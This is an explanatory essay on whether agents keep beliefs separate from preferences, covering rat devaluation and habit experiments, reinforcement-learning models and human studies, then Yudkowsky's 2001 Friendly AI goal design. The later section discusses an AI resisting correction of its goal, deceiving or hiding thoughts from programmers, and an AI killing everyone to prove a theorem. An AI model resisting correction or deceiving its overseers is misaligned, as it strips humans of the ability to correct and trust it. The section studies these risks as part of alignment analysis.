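Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggests instead that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. An operation with a 0.9 chance of a small benefit and a 0.1 chance of death will probably turn out to be good, but its expected goodness may be very low. Broome argues that this thesis is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents can accept it. An engineer could implement this thesis by having the agent estimate how good each outcome is and use the estimate as its utility. A new belief about what is good would then change what the agent pursues, which makes it even harder to distinguish its beliefs from its preferences by observing its behaviour.

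### Separation as a fact about mechanism

Suppose an engineer set the probability of a good egg to 0.5 in both cooks. The first cook's scores would become 5, 8 and 7, and she would switch to the saucer. The second cook's probability was already 0.5, so she would keep breaking the egg into the bowl. Before the edit, the two cooks would have made the same choice in every situation and responded in the same way to every piece of evidence. A list of all their choices would also satisfy Savage's axioms, so his theorem would assign it a probability function and a utility function, but the list would contain no probability for the engineer to edit.

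Whether beliefs and preferences are separate is therefore a question about how an agent produces its choices. Behaviour is evidence about this only when combined with assumptions about the mechanism. In an outcome devaluation test, for example, an experimenter might make a rat ill after it eats a certain food. The experimenter has to assume that the illness changed how much the rat wants the food but not its beliefs about how to get it. This assumption is reasonable, but the rat's choices alone couldn't establish it.

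An engineer who wants to correct an agent's beliefs without changing its values can edit the world model if the agent was built with a labelled world model and a labelled utility function. If the agent is a person or a trained network, the engineer first has to find out whether it contains parts that play those roles. Savage's theorem can't settle this, because it would supply a probability function and a utility function either way.

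## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, or because seeing the lever has come to trigger the press. As long as nothing changes, both explanations predict the same behaviour, and for much of the twentieth century psychologists had no good way to choose between them. Outcome devaluation gave them a way to test the two explanations. In a 1981 experiment reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson put rats off the food after they had learned to press for it, then checked whether they pressed less.

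### Making the food unpleasant

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some rats then ate pellets and were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The others received the pellets and the injection at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second, and also pressed less when returned to the lever.

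Pressing produced no food during this final test, so a rat could not learn to stop by pressing and tasting the pellet. To press less, it had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces these pellets, and that these pellets are now bad. A link from the lever to the press can't explain the decline in pressing, because the illness happened away from the lever and would not have weakened that link.

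In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, getting one for every press. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes the experiment in detail. Half the rats in each group learned to associate the pellets with illness, and the other half received harmless saline injections. In a test without food, the 100-pellet rats that had been ill pressed significantly less than the healthy ones, but the 500-pellet rats pressed about as much whether they had been ill or not. When Adams let the lever produce pellets again, all the rats with the aversion pressed less, including those in the 500-pellet group. The 500-pellet rats therefore did dislike the pellets, but their dislike had no effect on their pressing until pressing produced pellets again.

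Adams's later experiments suggest that repeating an action is not always enough to turn it into a habit. He had some rats press about 500 times for only 100 pellets. Rats trained over two days still responded to devaluation, while those trained over ten days did not. In a further experiment, rats received many free pellets while the lever was out of reach, then earned about as many by pressing as a lightly trained group did. These rats kept pressing after devaluation, whereas the lightly trained rats pressed less. Exposure to the food seems to matter as well as practice at the lever.

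Whether devaluation reduces pressing also depends on the reward schedule. Under a *ratio* schedule, the rat earns a pellet after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast earns twice as many pellets. Under an *interval* schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so extra presses earn almost no extra pellets. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. Control groups showed that neither the probability of a press producing a pellet nor the time between pellets explained the difference.

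Some rats never seem to form the habit. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions for different rewards and found that the actions remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive practice. Dickinson and others suggested in 1995 that rats with several options keep noticing that their rewards depend on their actions. A rat that presses one lever steadily rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. On this explanation, overtraining produces habits partly by making it harder for the animal to notice that the outcome depends on its action.

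### What illness changes in the rat

Devaluation by illness may change a rat's beliefs as well as its preferences. Balleine and colleagues describe two accounts of how it works. In one, the rat learns to treat sucrose as a signal of coming illness, which is a new belief about what sucrose leads to. In the other, the illness makes sucrose taste unpleasant, and the rat discovers its new value only by tasting it again.

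In several experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, thirsty rats that had pressed for sucrose and then fallen ill pressed less only if they had tasted sucrose again before the test. If sucrose acted as a signal, a single bout of illness should have been enough to reduce pressing. The rats seem instead to have had a stored value for sucrose that didn't change until they tasted it again.

Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats could show a devaluation effect without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that whether this happened depended on how close an action was to the food, so they trained 16 rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a fixed order for sucrose. Eight fell ill right afterwards and eight fell ill six hours later, a delay that earlier work had found too long to devalue the sucrose. In a test without sucrose, the rats that had fallen ill right away performed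 the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action too.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the test to identify habits. A rat could reason correctly about consequences and still press for food that would disgust it, because it hasn't yet updated its utility for the food. An out-of-date utility doesn't easily explain Adams's 1982 results, since the 100-pellet rats went through the same treatment and did press less. Without such a comparison group, an experimenter could easily mistake an out-of-date utility for a habit.

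### A matching test for beliefs

*Contingency degradation* leaves the food as attractive as ever but weakens or reverses the connection between pressing and food. Researchers measure this connection by

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

An experimenter can reduce ΔP to zero by giving the rat as much food when it doesn't press as when it does. In an *omission* test, pressing delays or prevents food, so ΔP is negative. An animal that acts on its beliefs about consequences should press less once it learns of the change.

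Nelson describes an omission test from 1998 in which rats had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then delivered sucrose at random times, about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. The rats with less training cut back on the lever that delayed sucrose, while those with more training pressed both levers at similar rates.

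Persistence is harder to interpret when the contingency between pressing and food changes than when the food is devalued. A rat can learn away from the lever that a food is now unpleasant, and the experimenter can check by offering it some. But to learn that the contingency has changed, the rat has to press at some times and not at others. A rat that presses constantly gets little evidence of the change, so it might keep pressing because it falsely believes the old contingency still holds.

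### Three ways to decide whether to press

Suppose pressing the lever gives food with probability 0.9, food is worth 10 and the effort of pressing is worth −1. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. After the illness, food is worth −5, so pressing is worth 0.9 × (−5) − 1 = −5.5. A model-based rat that has learned the food's new value works this out before touching the lever and doesn't press.

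A model-free rat has a cached value of 8 for pressing. Like the courier's stored scores, this value changes only when the rat takes the action, by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r − Q(s, a)],

where Q(s, a) is the cached value of action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, and the learning rate α sets how far the value moves each time. The difference in square brackets is the *prediction error*. If the action leads to a new situation in which more reward may follow, the rule adds the cached value of the best action there, usually discounted a little, to r. The illness happens away from the lever, so Q stays at 8.

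In a test without food, each press brings a reward of −1, for the effort. With α = 0.1, the cached value after n presses is −1 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below zero after 21 presses. A healthy rat's cached value falls in the same way, so the two rats should press equally, as Adams's overtrained rats roughly did. If the pellets return while the cached value is still 8, each press by the rat with the aversion brings −5.5 on average. Its cached value drops below zero after about nine presses, while the healthy rat's stays near 8. *Stimulus control of habits*, a rat study from 2023, also found that rats with an aversion pressed about as much as healthy rats when no food came, but pressed less once it returned.

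A rat might instead have only a stimulus-response strength, a tendency to press when it sees the lever. This strength contains no value to revise, so the rat also presses as usual in the test without food. If the pellets return, the nausea may punish pressing and weaken the tendency. Outcome devaluation can therefore distinguish a model-based rat from one with a cached value or a stimulus-response strength, but it doesn't distinguish the last two from each other.

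### Giving control to the less uncertain system

If animals can choose in both model-based and model-free ways, something has to determine which one controls an action. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain estimates each action's value in both ways, tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and acts on the less uncertain one. Model-based estimates are fairly good after a few observations, but the approximations that keep the search manageable introduce errors that more training doesn't remove. Model-free estimates start out very uncertain but eventually become accurate if the environment is stable.

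Suppose that after n rewards the planner's estimate has a variance of 1 + 4/n and the cached value has a variance of 20/n. The planner has the lower variance until n reaches 16, after which control passes to the cached value. This handover makes sense as long as the world stays the same. But when the food becomes unpleasant, the cached value's estimated uncertainty doesn't rise, because the rat hasn't yet pressed the lever and been disappointed. Control therefore stays with the cached value even though the planner would now do better.

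This proposal explains the effect of overtraining and predicts that actions close to the food should remain model-based for longer, since the planner has fewer steps to search. Adams's rats that were given free pellets are harder to explain. The free food gave them no direct experience of what pressing was worth, so it isn't obvious why it would make the cached value of pressing more certain.

### The two-step task

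In 2011 Daw and others introduced the two-step task, which tests for both kinds of choice in the same person without devaluing anything. The participant first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second stage with probability 0.7 and to the other option's second stage with probability 0.3. At the second stage the participant chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly over the experiment.

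The most informative trials are those with a rare transition. For example, someone might choose the left option, land in the stage that usually follows the right option, and win money. A simple model-free learner then becomes more likely to choose left again, because a reward followed that choice, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose right, because right is more likely to lead back to the stage where the reward was. The 17 people in the original study showed both tendencies, and many later studies used the balance between them to measure how much a person plans.

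Several findings count against reading this balance so directly. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a learner that doesn't plan can imitate planning if it remembers where the last reward came from. It can learn a rule such as "if the money was in the blue room, choose right", which takes no forecasting at the time of choice. Conversely, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that people who plan with a mistaken model of the task can appear partly model-free. When they gave participants clearer instructions, the participants' choices became almost entirely model-based. Wouter Kool and others had calculated that planning hardly increases earnings in the original task, so a person who doesn't plan may have judged it not worth the effort.

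The two-step task also doesn't test for habits in Adams's sense. Participants learn throughout, the rewards keep changing, and no response gets the long, stable practice that overtrained rats had. A person's model-free score on the task may be only weakly related to whether they would keep working for food they no longer wanted.

### Habits without values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in 2019 that researchers should stop equating habits with cached values. In their theory, a habit is a strength that increases whenever the animal performs an action in a situation, whatever follows. If H is the strength of the action just taken, the update is

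H ← H + α × (1 − H),

and the strengths of the alternatives shrink towards zero. With α = 0.1, an action that starts at zero has a strength of about 0.65 after ten repetitions and more than 0.99 after fifty. Reward has only an indirect effect. A goal-directed system, which does use values, chooses the rewarding action again and again, and the repetition builds the habit.

The theory of Miller and his co-authors differs from the cached-value account on what happens when a lever again delivers pellets to an overtrained rat that has developed an aversion to them. In the cached-value account, the value of pressing falls with every nauseating pellet. In Miller's theory, each press strengthens the habit further, so the rat can stop only if its goal-directed system intervenes. Adams's rats did press less once the pellets returned, but both accounts can explain that. A better test would be to make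 an animal repeat an unrewarded action, then see whether it keeps doing so when something better becomes available.

The results of the 1982 experiments are hard to explain by repetition alone, since the same number of presses had different effects when spread over two days than over ten. The theory of Miller and his co-authors also gives the goal-directed system less influence when outcomes depend only weakly on actions, which would explain why interval schedules produce habits so quickly.

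The two accounts also differ about what an investigator could learn from the stored numbers. A cached value of 8 reflects past reward, although nobody can recover the food's probability or utility from it. A habit strength of 0.99 reflects only how often the animal has performed the action, so an investigator couldn't tell from it whether the animal ever wanted the outcome.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

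In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and others reported the effect of overtraining in humans. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack; 16 trained for one day and 15 for three. Each participant then ate one kind until it lost its appeal. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show that more training makes people's habits stronger, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on the same side. One group of 36 had two practice trials with each signal, and the other 38 had 33 trials with each. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participants that no more shocks would come to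 it. A participant with a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that side. The longer training didn't make people more likely to do so. Thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with what Adams's rats had, but two of the five attempts used Tricomi's own task.

Two other teams also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. Most of their participants didn't press less for a snack after filling up on it, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both teams suggested that the task produces habits so effectively that one day is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think it more likely that many of these people still wanted the snack. The participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test, and they could save it for later.

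To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money instead of earning it. They analysed 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most participants stopped pressing for the devalued outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about its new value. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the two earlier studies and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less were more likely to look habitual.

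A decline in pressing after devaluation is much more informative than no decline, because someone who presses less must have used some knowledge of what pressing produces. Someone who carries on may have a habit, still want the food or be bored. Eder and Dignath (2019) point out in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that even sick rats have to approach and eat a food to develop an aversion to it, and may stop eating before the food has lost all its value.

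They also review experiments on a different kind of shortcut, in which a cue associated with a food makes an animal work harder for it. In one study, rats learned that one signal went with sucrose and another with pellets, and separately learned which action produced each food. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats worked less for it overall, but its signal still made them work harder for it. The signal seems to bring the food to mind and prompt the matching action without the rat evaluating the food. The link is therefore direct, even though it involves a predicted outcome.

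In people, this link appears to depend on how much the devaluation matters. In one experiment, researchers spoiled one flavour of lemonade with a bad-tasting additive. When participants had to drink their earnings straight after each block of the test, the spoiled lemonade's symbol no longer made them work harder for it. When they could take the lemonade home in bottles, the symbol lost its effect for only one block. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, scanned the brains of 41 people while a currency's symbol lost its effect because the currency had become worthless. They expected more activity in a region associated with cognitive control, which would have suggested that people were holding back a habit, but found less. They concluded that people had access to the currency's current value during the test.

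Contingency degradation has not produced an overtraining effect in people either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, each run over three days. Participants saw a shape on a screen and could respond to it once per second. During training, a response won coins with probability 0.6, and not responding won nothing. In the test, a response still won coins with probability 0.6, but not responding won them with probability 0.9, so the best strategy was to do nothing. In the first experiment, which analysed data from 50 students, the overtrained shape appeared in 24 two-minute training blocks and the standard shape in six.

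The table shows the share of seconds in which people responded. The last column gives their average rating of the effect of responding during the test, from −100 (it prevents coins) to 100 (it produces them). Each cell lists the value for the standard shape first, then the value for the overtrained one.

| Experiment | Responding in training | Responding in test | Rated effect in test |
|---|---|---|---|
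| 1 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.38 | −29, −26 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.63, 0.62 | −5, −6 |
| 3 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.38, 0.40 | −29, −27 |

Extra training made almost no difference in any of the experiments. In the first, the data were about seven times as likely if extra training had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. People responded much more in the second experiment's test than in the others, but they also thought that responding there did little harm. They may have thought this partly because people who respond nearly every second rarely see what happens when they don't. Their persistence could then be goal-directed behavior based on a mistaken belief.

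People may have habits that they can usually override if they have time to think. In an earlier experiment that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, participants responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but the same people followed their goals when they had longer. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) built on a test that gave participants half a second to respond. They looked for signs of conflict between habits and goals in people who do manage to switch away from the habitual response.

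Over three days, participants chose which of two aliens to feed with a cookie. The right choice won gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the wrong one won a coin worth 5. Some cookies appeared 3.5 times as often as others during training. The experimenters then announced that, say, gold was now worth nothing, so people shown a cookie that used to win gold should switch to the other alien to get the coin. Among the 33 people in the brain-scanning experiment, extra training made switching slower and less accurate relative to their performance in training. The delay suggests that the practised response interfered even when people chose correctly, but it doesn't show whether the interference came from a cached value or a habit strength.

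### Switching off the habit in the brain

Behaviour alone leaves many explanations open, so some of the best evidence for separate systems comes from animals in which researchers have disabled part of the brain. Nelson reviews experiments on two neighbouring parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, still responded to devaluation after training that normally produces habits. Damage to the rear of the inner part made rats insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation.

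In another experiment, researchers temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and overtrained rats began to respond to devaluation again. The rats must still have known what the lever produced, although this knowledge had stopped controlling their pressing.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found similar effects in mice whose heads were held still, which lets researchers record from the same brain cells for many days. The mice pressed a lever for chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink under an interval schedule for two or seven days. Before each devaluation test, they had 45 minutes to drink their fill of either the flavour they had been earning or the other one. The mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning. In the mice with seven days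 of training, the flavour they had drunk made no significant difference.

The same mice then had an omission test, in which the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless a press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more, so they received fewer drinks, and they still pressed more the next day. When Manusky and colleagues silenced cells in the dorsolateral striatum with a drug, overtrained mice became sensitive to both devaluation and omission. The agreement between the two tests makes it less likely that the overtrained mice were just thirstier or slower to notice the new rule.

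These experiments show that researchers can remove habitual control and leave goal-directed control in place, or the reverse, but they don't show that the goal-directed system keeps beliefs separate from preferences. An animal could pass both tests using a chain of associations from the lever to the food and from the food to disgust, without representing any probabilities or utilities.

Molinero and colleagues cite rat studies in which damage to hippocampal structures, which are important for memory, abolished sensitivity to contingency degradation but left sensitivity to devaluation intact. A rat with this damage can still learn that a food has become unpleasant and use what it already knows about the lever to avoid getting it. But it doesn't adjust when pressing the lever no longer affects whether food arrives. This suggests that the brain uses at least partly different mechanisms to revise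 beliefs about what actions do and preferences over their results.

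## Yudkowsky's 2001 design for a goal system with no independent subgoals

Rats and people have habits because evolution gave them more than one way to choose, but the designer of an artificial agent could try to leave habits out. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described an AI in which everything, even learning from failure, would come from forecasts and a single goal. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book-length text. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however intelligent it becomes.

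### Goals, subgoals and inherited value

In Yudkowsky's examples, an agent that wants a wet sponge will put it in water if it knows that water makes sponges wet, but will set it on fire if it thinks that fire does. An agent that wants a burnt sponge and thinks that water burns things will also put it in water. As in the courier's choice of route, changing either the belief or the preference can change the action.

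A *supergoal*, or top-level goal, is something the agent values whatever it leads to. A *subgoal* has value only because the agent expects it to lead to something else. Yudkowsky calls a goal system *cleanly causal* if one can describe it as containing only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. In such a system, the subgoal "get into the car" is just the belief that getting into the car leads to, say, arriving at work. The subgoal's *desirability* is the extent to which the agent expects it to lead to a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's AI, the only supergoal is Friendliness.

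The system uses these predictions to pass desirability back from outcomes to the events that lead to them. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing it is worth 8.94, so A has an advantage of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A inherits 83% of this, or 12.29. If one of A's results then becomes less valuable, so that doing A is worth only 19, the event's desirability falls to 8.35. The agent can work this out without trying anything, whereas a rat with a cached value for pressing a lever would have to press it to learn that the result had become less valuable.

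With unlimited computing power, the agent could do without subgoals and apply the expected utility rule, forecasting how far each action would fulfil the supergoal. Yudkowsky wants the agent to regard its subgoals as approximations to that calculation.

Desirability doesn't always pass along a whole chain of predictions. For example, setting off at noon normally leads to arriving at the station, and arriving at the station normally leads to catching the morning train, but setting off at noon never leads to catching the morning train. Suppose the train is worth 100, 95% of noon departures reach the station, and 90% of people who reach the station catch the train. Multiplying along the chain gives a noon departure a value of 85.5, but its true value is 0. The correct calculation is

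P(train | noon) = P(station | noon) × P(train | station, noon),

where the last factor is 0 instead of 0.9. An agent can use the general figure only if the way it reached the station makes no difference to whether it catches the train. If it had come to value reaching the station for its own sake, it would set off at noon anyway.

### Learning from failure without punishment

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that values a loud noise at 100. It has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, but knows almost nothing about the world. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes of light come shortly before loud noises, and that brighter flashes come before louder noises. It has also noticed that lighting up the monitor makes the room a little brighter, so it considers flashing the monitor to produce a noise.

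The AI gives an 80% chance to the hypothesis that flashes cause noise. If the hypothesis is true, a flash should work 95% of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76. Flashing itself subtracts 1. There is also a 1% chance that real lightning will strike at that moment, which gives waiting an expected payoff of 0.95 and adds 0.19 to the payoff of flashing. The net advantage of flashing is therefore 76.19 − 1 − 0.95 = 74.24.

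The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. In 100 cases where it flashes the monitor, the hypothesis would be true and a noise would follow in 76, it would be true but no noise would follow in 4, and it would be false and no noise would follow in 20. The silence rules out the first 76 cases. The hypothesis is true in 4 of the remaining 24, so its probability falls to about 17%. The table shows what happens if the AI tries again.

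| | Chance that flashes cause noise | Value of flashing, after cost | Value of waiting | Advantage of flashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flash | 80% | 75.19 | 0.95 | 74.24 |
| After one silence | 16.7% | 15.63 | 0.95 | 14.68 |
| After two silences | 0.99% | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.07 |

The AI stops after two attempts because its belief about what flashing does has changed, while its preferences have stayed the same. If the noise had been worth 110, the same beliefs would have justified a third attempt. If someone told the AI that the microphone had been unplugged the whole time, the two silences would no longer count as evidence, and it would flash the monitor again.

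Yudkowsky calls this *Bayesian reinforcement*, after the probability rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and argues that it can serve most of the functions that pain and pleasure serve in humans. The AI quickly gives up on an action that it expected to work nearly every time, because each failure is strong evidence against the hypothesis. It keeps trying for much longer if the action takes little effort and has a small chance of a large payoff. If a broader theory predicted that flashes would cause noise, the failure also counts against that theory.

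Yudkowsky contrasts this design with an "associational" system, in which desirability spreads between things that resemble or accompany each other. An AI of this kind that valued thunder would also come to value flashes, because the two occurred together. It would keep flashing the monitor even though no noise followed.

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that Bayesian reasoning is not enough to produce intelligence. He thought that reinforcement learning was fundamental and that reasoning emerges from it, because a learner must work out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Yudkowsky replied the next day, in an email titled *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), that reinforcement learning instead emerges from Bayesian reasoning.

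The monitor example supports only part of Yudkowsky's answer. It shows how an agent can drop a bad idea without a separate punishment mechanism. But the AI in the example starts with the right kind of hypothesis, along with a probability for it and an expected success rate, so the example doesn't show how an agent would pick out a promising cause from thousands of candidates, which is closer to Hibbard's problem.

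### Supplying a belief in place of a drive

A young AI might not realise that curiosity is useful. Yudkowsky would have its programmers tell it that curiosity leads to discoveries, rather than give it an independent drive to explore. He calls such statements *programmer affirmations*. The AI treats them as evidence, like anything else it sees or hears.

Suppose the AI initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true. It expects the programmers to affirm the claim 90% of the time if it is true, and once in 10,000 times if it is false. Hearing the affirmation raises its probability to 99.9%. The size of this increase depends mainly on how rarely the programmers affirm falsehoods. If they affirmed true claims only 9% of the time, the probability would still rise to 99%, but if they instead affirmed false claims 10% of the time, it would rise only to 50%.

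If programmers exaggerate their confidence, saying they are 99% sure when they are really 80% sure, the AI will eventually notice that one in five of these statements is wrong and treat "99%" as meaning 80%. Yudkowsky also acknowledges a circularity, since the AI's confidence in its programmers rests partly on what they have told it about their own reliability. The AI can check their record, but reassurance might never persuade an AI that started out convinced their statements were worthless.

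Yudkowsky would make a belief in curiosity persist through disappointments, as a drive would, by telling the AI in advance that curiosity rarely leads to anything useful but is sometimes very valuable. If the AI is 98% sure that one attempt in a thousand leads to a discovery, its confidence is still 90% after 1,694 failures in a row, and doesn't fall to 10% until 6,086. If a discovery added 10,000 units of utility and each attempt subtracted 1, the AI would also give up after about 6,086 failures. Until then, it might seem to value exploration for its own sake.

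As the AI gains experience, it should find its own evidence for the claim. The affirmation then becomes an ordinary belief, which the AI would keep even if it forgot what the programmers had said.

Yudkowsky says there is "never any valid reason" to turn one of the programmers' subgoals into a supergoal of the AI. Suppose the programmers want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself. If they made self-improvement a second supergoal and gave it more weight than Friendliness, the AI would pursue it even where it harmed people. Yudkowsky would instead have them tell the AI why they want it to improve itself. If the reason is that a more capable Friendly AI could help more people later, self-improvement will be desirable only as far as that reason holds.

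In Yudkowsky's extreme case, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI converts the whole solar system into computers to get more computing power, killing everyone. This plan would defeat its purpose if proving the hypothesis were a subgoal of helping the person who asked, but an AI whose only supergoal was the proof would have no reason to reject it.

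The rule has a loophole, though. If the programmers can't find an honest chain of reasons for some behaviour they need, Yudkowsky lets them affirm that it eventually leads to Friendliness. The system is still cleanly causal in form, but a programmer could use this to install almost any preference as an unexplained belief. The separation then depends both on the design and on the programmers being right about what they affirm.

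### Errors at the top and the cost of forecasting

If all desirability comes from one supergoal, an error in that goal changes the desirability of everything else, and the AI has no independent drives that might restrain it. The AI could also resist correction, because replacing the supergoal would usually leave the current one less fulfilled.

Yudkowsky's answer is to have the AI treat its supergoal as a fallible hypothesis about what Friendliness is. According to Alex_Altair's wiki summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, the goal then has a probability, and the programmers' statements about Friendliness are evidence about it. This is similar to Broome's suggestion that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Treating the supergoal as a hypothesis makes it correctable by moving much of its content into the AI's beliefs, but the AI still needs a standard for what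 counts as evidence about Friendliness, and that standard could also be wrong.

Hibbard complained that the institute's guidelines relied on terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. He feared that wealthy organisations would define them to suit themselves. Yudkowsky replied that the 2001 text was "confessedly incomplete", and that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it can perform.

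Forecasting the results of every action also takes a lot of computation. Yudkowsky suggests using quick rules of thumb to come up with plans and checking the full consequences only before carrying one out. The AI still has to decide how far ahead to look. Dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window requires more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, and an AI that misjudges this may never apply what it knows about gravity and human bodies. It might also corrupt its entire memory through a million small decisions that each seemed too minor to check.

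Yudkowsky claims that a well-designed AI with this goal system would never be more than 1% slower than an associational one. He offers this as a challenge to critics and gives no measurement or proof. A fairer test of speed would compare the design with an agent that carries out stored responses without evaluating anything.

Yudkowsky does expect his AI to form some habits. Suppose a programmer asks it for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. The AI gets used to starting its answer with "six", and when the programmer asks at 7:13, it answers "6:13". Yudkowsky would have the AI record which subgoal each habit serves, so that it can drop the habit when the subgoal no longer applies. A rat that kept such a record would stop pressing the lever once it learned to dislike the food.

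Other shortcuts are deliberate. An *injunction* is a rule that the agent follows even when it predicts that breaking the rule would turn out better in the case at hand. Someone who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early does so even on days when the extra time looks wasted, because missing a flight is so much worse than waiting. Yudkowsky's example for an AI is that it should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. A young AI that thinks it has found a good reason to do so is more likely to be mistaken than right. The rule is still a subgoal, since a belief about the AI's own unreliability justifies it. But it works only if the AI follows it without reconsidering each time, so the AI's forecast for a particular case doesn't affect whether it obeys.

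### What the dog learned

Yudkowsky could specify that his AI learns from failure by revising its beliefs, but animals and trained machines may or may not learn this way. Commenters on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* argued about whether a dog that barks less after being poked with a hot poker has revised its beliefs. One commenter thought the dog had learned a belief about pain, an explanation much like Yudkowsky's account of his AI.

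The commenter who suspected that a connection had merely weakened objected that a belief would require the dog to remember the poker indefinitely and find that memory whenever it had a reason to bark, which is implausible given how quickly dogs decide to bark. The defender of the belief account replied that nobody expects to find a utility function inside an animal, and that a model can help predict behaviour without matching the biology. The objector answered that the biology affects the predictions, because an animal that relies on shortcuts makes characteristic mistakes.

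An experiment in which the dog watches its owner throw the poker away could provide some evidence. If the dog had stopped barking because it expected the poker, it should start again as soon as it understands that the poker has gone. If the punishment had only weakened a connection, the dog should stay quiet until something strengthens the connection again. A quick return to barking would favour the explanation based on belief. Continued silence would be harder to interpret, since the dog might expect its owner to fetch another poker.

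The same uncertainty applies to an AI that learns from rewards. If its designers reward it for exploring, it may acquire the belief that exploration leads to discoveries, or just a tendency to explore. Either would earn the same reward during training, but only an AI with the belief would stop exploring when someone explained that there was nothing left to discover. Yudkowsky's design assumes that programmers can give an AI the belief directly, without the tendency.

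In a 2001 article that Yudkowsky later criticised in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard proposed relying on reinforcement instead. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more capable machines as their basic emotional values, with human happiness reinforcing the machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraging it. This makes the reward signal the source of a machine's values, whereas in Yudkowsky's design feedback changes only the machine's beliefs about how to fulfil a goal it already has.

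### How Yudkowsky and his institute later judged the text

Yudkowsky soon distanced himself from the work. His homepage later advised readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum thread from about ten years after publication, a reader asked whether the text was still worth reading. Commenters reported that Yudkowsky considered it obsolete, and one said that his later proposal of coherent extrapolated volition had largely replaced it. Another said that several people at the institute thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else. These accounts are second-hand, but people at the institute seem to have disagreed about its value.

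The newer proposal removed the undefined terms that Hibbard had complained about. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed this change but thought the proposal still paid too little attention to politics. The proposal also kept the distinction between beliefs and values that Wei Dai later questioned.

Yudkowsky's later Arbital entry on consequentialist cognition uses the same analysis of subgoals to explain the paperclip machine's self-improvement. He had already noted in 2001 that some subgoals, such as becoming more effective, would arise under many different supergoals. He didn't think this was "a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a subgoal cannot override the supergoal it serves. The Arbital entry, by contrast, counts deceiving programmers among the strategies that arise by default.

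## The delusion box and agents that can alter their own reward signal

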